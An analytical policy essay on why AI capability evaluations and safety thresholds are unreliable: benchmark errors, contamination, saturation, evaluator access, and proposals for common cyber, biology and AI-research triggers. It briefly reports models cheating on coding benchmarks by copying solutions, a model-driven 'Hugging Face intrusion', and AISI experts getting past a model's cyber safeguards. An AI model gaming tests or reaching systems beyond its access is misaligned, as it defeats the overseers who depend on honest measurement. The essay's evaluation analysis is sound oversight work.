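Even careful benchmark designers make many mistakes. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems that experts wrote and checked. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems by correcting 135 and removing 12.

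Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that all models' scores rose after the correction, while their ranking stayed broadly similar. The old version was therefore still useful for comparing models but would have been a poor basis for a fixed score threshold. In the worst case, where every error made a problem unsolvable, a model that could solve 70% of the sound problems would have scored only about 41%, so a 50% threshold would not have flagged it.

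The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified had errors in both directions. Its 500 tasks come from open-source software projects, and hidden tests check whether the model's code works. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that engineers examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these, or about 82 tasks. In one case, the hidden tests required a specific function name that the instructions never mentioned.

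If no model could solve any of those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so the benchmark may have caused part of the apparent slowdown.

Contamination, by contrast, raised scores. The tasks and their solutions are public, and every frontier model OpenAI checked could reproduce details of some of them from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added about 6 points to its score. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out, since one depends on the tests and the other on each model's training data. OpenAI examined only tasks that a model often failed, so it would also have missed most tests that were too lenient.

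OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249.

The best model nevertheless passed 80.3% of the tasks. Even if it solved every sound task, it must also have passed about a third of the broken ones. Some tests were so lenient that incomplete solutions could pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks. Some models also cheated by copying solutions from the projects' records. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding this.

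An outside audit, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of the benchmark's tasks were unsolvable. This is compatible with OpenAI's higher figure because that figure also includes tasks that are too easy to pass. Both audits suggest that a difference of a few points on this benchmark is poor evidence about whether a model has reached a threshold for AI research.

### Saturation

Failure on an easy test is reassuring, because a model that can't plan an attack on paper is unlikely to give much help with a real one. Once models pass and the test is saturated, it can no longer rule out the danger, but passing doesn't show that the danger is real.

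Models have reached near-perfect scores on OpenAI's written questions about planning a biological attack, so two models with the same score could differ slightly or enormously in ability.

Saturated tests are a particular problem when developers compare a new model with an older one that they have already judged safe, which Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* says they often do. The two models look alike on a saturated test, so the developer may wrongly conclude that the new one is no more dangerous. A more cautious developer could instead treat a harmless model as dangerous because no remaining test could show that it was safe. The Forum, an industry body for the leading AI developers, advises them to choose benchmarks that still separate models of different ability.

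Faulty questions make it harder to tell when a test is saturated. If 3 of 100 questions have wrong answer keys, a perfect model scores 97 and still appears to have room for improvement. Only a review of the three failures would show that the answer keys are wrong.

When benchmarks no longer help, the Forum suggests testing whether a model removes a specific bottleneck, or simulating a large part of an attack, for example in a trial with novices. These methods can give stronger evidence but take longer.

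### Delay

Models may change considerably before a result is available, and old results usually understate what current models can do. Leading models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro, for example, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Part of that rise may come from the benchmark's faults, but a score from the start of the period would still have been useless by the end.

Outside assessments face the same problem. METR ran its first risk assessment exercise in February and March 2026, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. It published the report on 19 May, when the findings were at least seven weeks old. If time horizons double every 89 days, they would have grown by nearly half in seven weeks.

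Testing faster reduces the delay but leaves less time for elicitation. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test Astra before its release, but SecureBio got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, says that at least 20 are often necessary. SecureBio had to narrow its assessment, so it is more likely to have missed something.

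Even a thorough test just before release can come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face intrusion arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. It has an interest in this proposal because it hopes to do the work itself, but its argument about timing is sound.

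### What outside evaluators can see

A developer that tests its own model can make any of these errors without outsiders noticing. It also has a commercial reason to prefer a result below the threshold. Independent evaluators should reduce both problems, but they depend on the developer for access.

An evaluator may get only a few days with a nearly finished model, or it may get internal records and interviews with staff. According to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), some evaluators publish their own reports after the company has reviewed and possibly redacted them, while in other cases the company publishes its own summary of the findings.

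Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR better terms for its first risk report, letting it test internal models and publish its conclusions without their approval. But according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could decide which parts of their non-public evidence METR used. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) says the published report doesn't mark every place where supporting context is missing. Readers therefore can't tell how much the missing material would affect the report's conclusions.

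Some agreements include an exit clause that lets the developer keep adverse findings private and disclose only that a review took place. The published record could then be misleading even if every report in it is accurate. For example, if four of ten reviews found a serious problem and developers suppressed two of those four, the public would see problems in two of eight published reports, or 25%, when the true rate was 40%.

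Evaluators can also have conflicts of interest. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and NPR notes that Accenture also promotes Anthropic's products to businesses. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but says that its need for access to their models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship". OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of its problems. These conflicts are more likely to soften findings than to exaggerate them, though they don't show that any particular result is wrong.

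Companies have recently promised outsiders more access. The White House accord of September 2026 includes a voluntary pledge to work with an external auditor or evaluator, and OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement gives them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged.

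*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) states the central difficulty in its title and discusses how to make the results of evaluators' access useful. An evaluator could spend months inside a company and publish only the sentence "we found no serious concerns". Readers would know that the evaluator had access but would have no evidence to assess.

Writing about the risk of losing control of AI systems, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the industry can't develop safety standards if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. She thinks companies' claims about this risk are mostly too vague to verify, so outside investigators should first produce much more concrete evidence. Publishing that evidence would let companies learn from one another and let independent scientists, who gain less from rapid progress, help set standards. It would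 also make overly friendly or incompetent evaluators easier to identify.

Cotra's argument, which is her own view and not METR's, applies to capability thresholds too. Irregular reported that it saw no successful attacks by Astra on fully hardened targets, so readers can compare its results with OpenAI's definition of Critical. If Irregular had published only an overall opinion, nobody outside could have noticed the gap between the results and the definition. Cotra accepts that complete transparency isn't possible. METR explained its methods in its report on the Hugging Face intrusion but left out the prompts and code.

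### Whether companies act on the findings

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* looks at what happens after outsiders find a problem. It covers 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026, which contain 1,120 separate findings. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that could pose a credible safety hazard by the developers' own standards, and 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

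The company gave no specific and proportionate public response to 154 of those 179 findings (86%). Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% probably overstates how often companies do nothing, because a measure counted as a response only if it was public and the company explicitly linked it to the finding. A company that quietly fixed a flaw, or announced a new safeguard without crediting the evaluator, would count as not responding. Still, if most fixes are invisible, outsiders can't tell whether crossing a threshold leads to better safeguards. Companies could largely settle the question by publishing a short reply to each serious finding and letting the evaluator test the fix.

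### Why developers withhold test details

Developers have good reasons to keep some details private. Published questions can end up in the training data of later models, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI now calls for more privately written benchmarks. In biology, detailed questions and answers about dangerous work could help an attacker. Reports can also reveal trade secrets or weaknesses in a company's safeguards. OpenAI's recommendations for what evaluators should disclose are therefore "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns".

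These reasons for secrecy are much stronger for the test questions than for the test conditions. OpenAI itself recommends disclosing the harness, the budget, the number of attempts and how evaluators checked for cheating and refusals. In most cases, publishing these details wouldn't help anyone build a weapon or train a model to pass the test. Epoch AI, for example, has published 12 of its 338 FrontierMath problems, along with the prompt, the token limits and the code, and keeps the other problems private.

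Keeping questions private also makes faults harder to find. An outsider could audit SWE-bench Pro because the tasks were public, but the FrontierMath correction depended on Epoch AI checking its own work. A private test therefore needs someone independent to review the questions.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a compromise for approved private evaluators. The company and an oversight body would receive the full findings, including confidential material, while the public would get a structured statement of the result, the limits of what the evaluators examined and the weaknesses of the assessment. This would keep dangerous details confidential while letting someone other than the developer check them. The proposal only partly answers Cotra's objection, because the public would have to trust the oversight body's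 judgement.

### How to detect each error

| Error | Usual direction of bias | Measurement that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts and cheating | Model looks more capable | Human review of successful runs, with scores before and after removing invalid ones |
| Single-question tests of safeguards | Model looks safer | Failure rate over whole conversations |
| Unreliable automated grading | Either | Agreement with human graders on a random sample |
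| Weak elicitation | Model looks less capable | Scores for the same model with several harnesses and budgets |
| Tests that reject correct answers | Model looks less capable | Expert review of failed tasks |
| Tests that accept incomplete answers | Model looks more capable | Expert review of passed tasks |
| Contamination | Model looks more capable | Scores on new, unpublished questions of similar difficulty |
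| Saturation | New model looks no more capable than the last | Scores on a harder test, and a review of the remaining failures |
| Delay | Current models look less capable | The same test on the newest internal model, with the date of testing |
| Selective disclosure | Model or company looks safer | Comparison of published findings with the full record by an independent body |

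## What a common threshold can claim on present evidence

A common minimum threshold would give every AI developer the same baseline trigger for stronger safeguards and a shared way of measuring it, though any developer could set a stricter trigger. The argument for such a threshold has three premises: that differences between developers' triggers weaken safety, that all developers could measure a shared trigger in the same way, and that the measurement tracks real risk.

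### Whether different triggers weaken safety

Anterola and colleagues argue that differing thresholds put pressure on the strictest companies. A company with a vague or lenient threshold can release a model quickly and still claim to have made much the same commitments as its competitors. If those competitors lose customers by being more careful, they have a reason to relax their own rules.

The companies partly agree. Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind acknowledges that its framework can protect society only if other developers provide similar protection. OpenAI takes other developers into account when it judges how much risk its own model would add. This is sensible for a single decision, but it can lower standards over time. If one company releases a dangerous model without safeguards, a second could argue that its own equally capable model adds little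 further risk, and drop its safeguards too.

This is plausible, but Anterola and colleagues don't name a company that weakened a threshold because a competitor's was weaker. Their main example is a pair of models from April 2026.

### Two models in April 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High in cyber, introduced deployment safeguards, launched a Trusted Access programme and published its test results. Anterola and colleagues judge that Mythos Preview also met OpenAI's definition of High. For example, AISI found that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking challenges. But Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so the result didn't trigger any commitment.

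Anterola and colleagues call Mythos Preview much the stronger model because it completed AISI's simulated network takeover in six of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5. But the six completions came from a later checkpoint, and the two models' results were close in April. An outside analysis they cite puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in writing exploits, but finds a less clear advantage in discovering flaws. The example supports their point equally well if the two models were about equal, since similar abilities triggered a commitment at one company and none at the other.

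The difference in actual protection was smaller, and Anthropic, the company without a cyber threshold, may have kept the tighter control. It gave Mythos Preview first to trusted defenders instead of opening it to the public. Anterola and colleagues guess that a model at that level adds $0.32 billion of harm a year under vetted access and $39.3 billion under public access with safety filters. AISI's experts also got past GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, so crossing a threshold doesn't guarantee that the resulting safeguards work.

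What happened in April 2026 is therefore good evidence that the companies' commitments differed, but poor evidence that a missing threshold led to weaker safeguards. Commitments still matter, because Anthropic chose its restrictions itself and had no cyber threshold that would have stopped it from lifting them a month later. A common threshold would probably have changed little for Anthropic in April, but it would matter more for a less cautious company with an equally capable model.

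Biology is a better example of the problem. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both treated new models as having reached their lower biological thresholds as a precaution, while Google DeepMind judged in November that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its own. Gemini 3 Pro may have been less dangerous, or Google DeepMind may have required stronger evidence. Outsiders can't tell which without a shared test and standard of proof.

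Companies would also need to agree on what happens when a model reaches a common threshold. Of the twelve company policies that METR compared, nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. The same test result could therefore stop a release at one company and lead only to closer monitoring at another.

### How far the evidence supports the three verdicts

Anterola and colleagues reach a different verdict in each domain.

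| Domain | Their verdict | Can everyone measure it the same way? | Does it track risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | A provisional trigger, the first completion of AISI's simulated attack | Mostly, if everyone uses the same budget, software and number of attempts | Partly, since the simulated network has no defenders |
| Biology | A specification without a number | Not yet, because the expert estimates it needs don't exist | Unknown, since there are no comparable attacks to check against |
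| AI research | A usable rule, progress at five times the trend for three months | Yes, once everyone agrees on the index and the baseline | Indirectly, since it measures speed and not harm |

The cyber trigger is a reasonable sign that a model can carry out a long attack without help. It doesn't show that the danger becomes severe at exactly that point. At least two leading models have already crossed it, so it would now be useful mainly for developers a few months behind, especially those that publish their models' weights.

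For more capable models, Anterola and colleagues propose one level for discovering flaws autonomously and another for carrying out complete attacks on hardened targets. They cite TitanCA, a system of cooperating AI agents that found 203 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. They judge that TitanCA meets the discovery level for open-source software but not the level for complete attacks. TitanCA also shows why testing a model alone may not be enough, since outsiders could build a system around the model that reaches a level the developer's own set-up did not.

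In biology, the verdict fits the evidence well. The proposed trigger would use a simulation that combines expert estimates for each stage of an attack. It would apply if, at the 90th percentile of the results, AI multiplied the chance of success by an agreed factor, such as two. With that factor, a 10% chance that AI at least doubles the success rate would be enough.

The rule therefore depends on uncertainty as well as the best estimate. Active Site's trial, which covered only laboratory work and not a whole attack, estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing its core tasks by 1.32, with a 95% interval of 0.69 to 2.35. If the uncertainty is symmetrical on a ratio scale, the 90th percentile is about 1.97, so a result that showed no clear effect would almost have met a twofold trigger. With the same estimate and an interval half as wide on that scale, the 90th percentile would fall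 to about 1.6, so developers have a good reason to run larger trials.

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge another limitation of the biological specification. They designed it for attacks with mass casualties, but SB 53 covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A model could make smaller attacks much easier without meeting its trigger.

The AI research rule is the easiest to calculate, but calling it "usable" overstates the case while its baseline is undecided. The rule also refers to acceleration caused by AI, and its calculation can't establish that cause. Anterola and colleagues reply that faster progress could justify extra safety measures whatever the cause, because it would also increase the risks from cyberattacks and weapons. This is a good argument for testing models more often when progress speeds up, but a weaker one for safeguards aimed at automated research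 itself, such as tighter control of AI agents inside the company. Those safeguards would do little about an acceleration that came from extra computing power.

### Which missing inputs could reverse a verdict

Anterola and colleagues rate each uncertain input by whether it could change a verdict. They give the baseline cost of cybercrime a high rating because every dollar figure scales with it. But for any baseline from $100 billion to $1 trillion, the estimate for public access to a model like Mythos Preview stays above their $1 billion limit and the estimate for vetted access stays below it, so a better baseline would change the estimates but neither verdict.

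| Missing input | What it could change |
|---|---|
| Total cost of cybercrime | Only the size of the harm estimate |
| How the cost divides among types of attack | Mostly the size, since $18.25 billion remains even without any added harm from mass-market crime |
| How well vetted access keeps attackers out | The verdict on vetted access, if exposure is a little over three times their guess |
| Models' performance against active defenders | The choice of cyber trigger, if models that complete the simulated attack usually fail on defended networks |
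| Number of biological attacks attempted, and deaths per attack | The expected number of deaths, but not whether AI doubles the chance of success |
| AI's effect on each stage of a biological attack | Whether biology can have a working trigger at all |
| Baseline pace of AI progress | The AI research verdict, since one comparison of OpenAI models gave 5.6 times the lowest baseline and 1.8 times the highest |
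| AI's share of an acceleration | The AI research verdict, but only if the rule requires AI to be the cause |

Their list omits the baseline period in AI research, although choosing a different period can reverse the result for the same pair of models. Regulators or companies could set the period without new data.

The proposed trigger compares the success of biological attempts with and without AI, so the number of attempts and deaths cancels out and doesn't affect whether a model has crossed the threshold. Better figures could still change which safeguards should follow, because they determine how many deaths a doubling would cause, and therefore how much it is worth spending to prevent it.

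### How developers act without proof

Developers already apply safeguards before they know that a model is dangerous. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 met its threshold for help with known weapons, so it provisionally treated the threshold as crossed and activated stricter protections. OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. When it released GPT-5 the following month, OpenAI said it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met its High threshold in biology, but it treated the model as High.

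These precautionary designations reverse the burden of proof. The developer adds safeguards unless it can show that the model is safe enough, rather than waiting for evidence of danger as it would under an ordinary threshold. This suits biology, where a developer can almost always argue that the danger is unproven by pointing to some stage of an attack that nobody has tested.

Developers don't apply the same precaution at every level. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic found it "less clear" that it could rule out the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons, for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. It kept both models at the lower level. In June 2026, it concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of the higher threshold but introduced protective measures against that risk as well. This was probably safer than waiting for certainty, but outsiders couldn't have predicted the decision from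 the threshold.

A precautionary designation can also last indefinitely. OpenAI still treated GPT-5.5 as High in biology in April 2026, while describing its effect on biological risk as "modest". Once the safeguards are in place, the company has less reason to pay for a trial that would show whether they are necessary.

### When weak evidence is enough

A simple calculation shows when precaution makes sense. Let C be the cost of the safeguards, and L the loss they would prevent, after subtracting that cost. Let p be the probability that the loss would occur without them. If a developer adopts safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, it wastes C. If it doesn't adopt them and the loss occurs, the result is worse by L. Adopting them is worthwhile if:

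p × L > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C ÷ (C + L)

If safeguards cost $100 million and would prevent a loss of $10 billion, the break-even probability is 100 ÷ 10,100, or about 1%. If they would prevent only half the loss, L falls to about $5 billion and the break-even probability rises to about 2%.

| Cost of safeguards | Loss of $1 billion | Loss of $10 billion | Loss of $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
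| $10 million | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| $100 million | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| $1 billion | 50% | 9% | 1% |

Suppose experts' estimates of the chance of a $10 billion loss range from 2% to 20%. Safeguards costing $100 million are worthwhile at any of these estimates, so the experts don't need to settle their disagreement first. But for safeguards costing $1 billion, such as a long pause in development, the break-even probability is 9%, so whether they are worthwhile depends on which estimate is right.

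The same evidence may justify having a threshold but still be too weak to show where it should be. One expert might think the chance of loss reaches 1% when a model completes a simulated attack 5% of the time, and another might think it does so only at 50%. They would agree that a model that succeeds 60% of the time needs safeguards, but disagree about one that succeeds 20% of the time.

The formula has its own weaknesses. C is hard to measure because it should include the benefits people lose, for example when a filter refuses a vaccine researcher or a defender can't get access to a model. And if the possible loss is large enough, almost any suspicion is enough to justify safeguards. For a loss of $10 trillion, $100 million of safeguards breaks even at a probability of 0.001%, and nobody can reliably estimate a probability that small.

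Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too soon may entrench ineffective rules, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. A fixed review date would reduce the risk of entrenching ineffective rules. If a company had to justify a precautionary safeguard again each year, it would also have a reason to collect the missing evidence.

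The formula also helps explain why companies might want a common threshold. Suppose a company would bear only 5% of a $10 billion loss, or $500 million, because most of the harm would fall on other people. Its break-even for $100 million of safeguards is then about 17%, compared with about 1% if it bore the whole loss. If the safeguards would also cost it $400 million in sales to a less careful competitor, C rises to $500 million and the break-even to 50%.

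A threshold that applied to both companies could remove the lost sales and bring the break-even back to 17%. It wouldn't close the gap between 17% and 1%, which exists because other people bear most of the harm. Closing that gap would take legal liability, regulation or a company that voluntarily gives weight to harm to others.

### Alternatives to a shared measurement

Companies could agree on wording alone, using the same description of a dangerous ability while each company chooses its own tests. This would be quicker than agreeing on a benchmark, and it wouldn't tie them all to a test that may saturate within months. In biology, the companies' lower thresholds already describe roughly the same ability.

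But companies can apply different standards under the same wording. In April 2026, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons covered models that "significantly help" expert-backed teams. As Anterola and colleagues report, Anthropic conceded in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that many models already did this, if the wording was taken literally. It concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold because the literal reading didn't match the risk it had in mind. Its current policy uses different wording. Since one company found two readings of its own threshold, several companies would probably interpret a common one in more ways.

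Developers could keep the existing thresholds and add earlier warning levels for specific bottlenecks. A warning level might depend on how much faster novices finish a harmless laboratory task with AI, or how often an expert has to correct the model. Developers can collect this evidence without coming close to building a weapon, and they could commit in advance to a modest safeguard at each level.

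The drawback is that each level needs its own evidence, and more levels mean more false alarms. If a harmless model had an independent 5% chance of triggering each of five warnings, it would trigger at least one about 23% of the time. That rate would be acceptable if a warning led only to further testing, but not if it stopped a release.

Anthropic's policy already uses case-by-case safety arguments for biology. Version 3.2 called for "a compelling argument" that the model doesn't significantly increase the likelihood of individuals or small teams causing catastrophic harm. This approach lets a developer use all the available evidence, including evidence about safeguards, and makes it harder to pass by doing well on one narrow test.

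This approach also requires someone to decide what is compelling. If the developer decides, two companies with identical evidence can reach opposite conclusions. An independent reviewer would help, as would combining the approach with a common trigger. A company could be required to produce a safety argument after a certain test result, but the result would not determine whether the argument succeeds.

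**Safety margins.** A developer could set its trigger well below the level it considers dangerous, to allow for weak tests and rapid progress. In cyber, a trigger at an average of 16 steps in AISI's simulated attack would have covered Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two months before it announced Mythos Preview. A trigger at 11 steps would have covered Opus 4.5, released more than four months before the announcement. But it would also have restricted GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that got about as far as Opus 4.5 and that many defenders could use.

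The size of the margin should depend on how long safeguards take to prepare. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 89 days, it grows about fourfold in six months. A company that needed six months to prepare would have to start when its models could handle tasks about a quarter as long as the dangerous ones. A margin reduces the harm from a misplaced threshold, but the company would still have to estimate the dangerous length.

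### Recent steps towards shared standards

No existing law enforces a common threshold. Anterola and colleagues point out that SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, not for falling short of a shared minimum. They think the EU's Code of Practice or a successor to SB 53 could enforce one. Singer and colleagues note that SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, which could make disclosures more comparable even if the thresholds still differ.

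The American government has so far relied on voluntary agreements. On 3 December 2026, officials met the companies that had signed the White House accord and set deadlines for some of its promises. According to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The controls are partly meant to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. They address incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion, but they don't define a level of ability that every company must treat as dangerous.

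The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities is a voluntary document from the White House and several leading companies. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees it as a path towards self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, but thinks it leaves other questions of AI governance unanswered.

Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the three companies also plan to create their own standards body, modelled on FINRA, the industry body that oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine its members and expel them. A similar body for AI could enforce a shared threshold if it had those powers and could inspect the evidence.

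OpenAI has also proposed a shared measurement. On 22 November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for common limits that developers would not cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) reports that the limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki didn't propose a first limit or a date. Eight days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* offered what the company calls a starting point for shared safety standards.

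Perplexity would give regulators a continuous measure, but companies can't yet compare their scores. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki acknowledges that companies use different training and test data. He also notes that perplexity doesn't correspond to any particular task. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that the logarithm of OpenAI's score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8, an improvement of about 0.2. If using different test text shifted the logarithm of a company's score by 0.05, the shift would equal about a quarter of that improvement.

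Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, still considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures. That seems right. A common set of private test texts could make the scores comparable, but someone would have to link a score to a danger, as with any other capability threshold.

International steps have focused on sharing evidence. On 9 November, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among seven companies that signed a joint text announced in Paris. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the text supports independent assessments that cover malicious use and loss of control, and a public directory of non-sensitive results. The French announcement gave no timetable or sanctions. The directory could still help if it recorded test conditions as well as scores.

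In October, the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more, mostly in computing and model credits, along with access to their models. The lab will start by working to detect biological threats earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster. That work could reduce the harm from an attack, but it won't directly measure how much AI helps an attacker at each stage.

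The lab could take on that work later, since it will bring together biologists and AI specialists and have access to advanced models. But it would then have a conflict of interest, because it depends on credits from two of the companies it might have to assess. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that the same funding package includes an additional £120 million for AISI's testing and research, which is more immediately useful for thresholds. A laboratory trial large enough to detect a doubling in novices' success would cost roughly $8 million, so money alone needn't prevent AISI from commissioning one.
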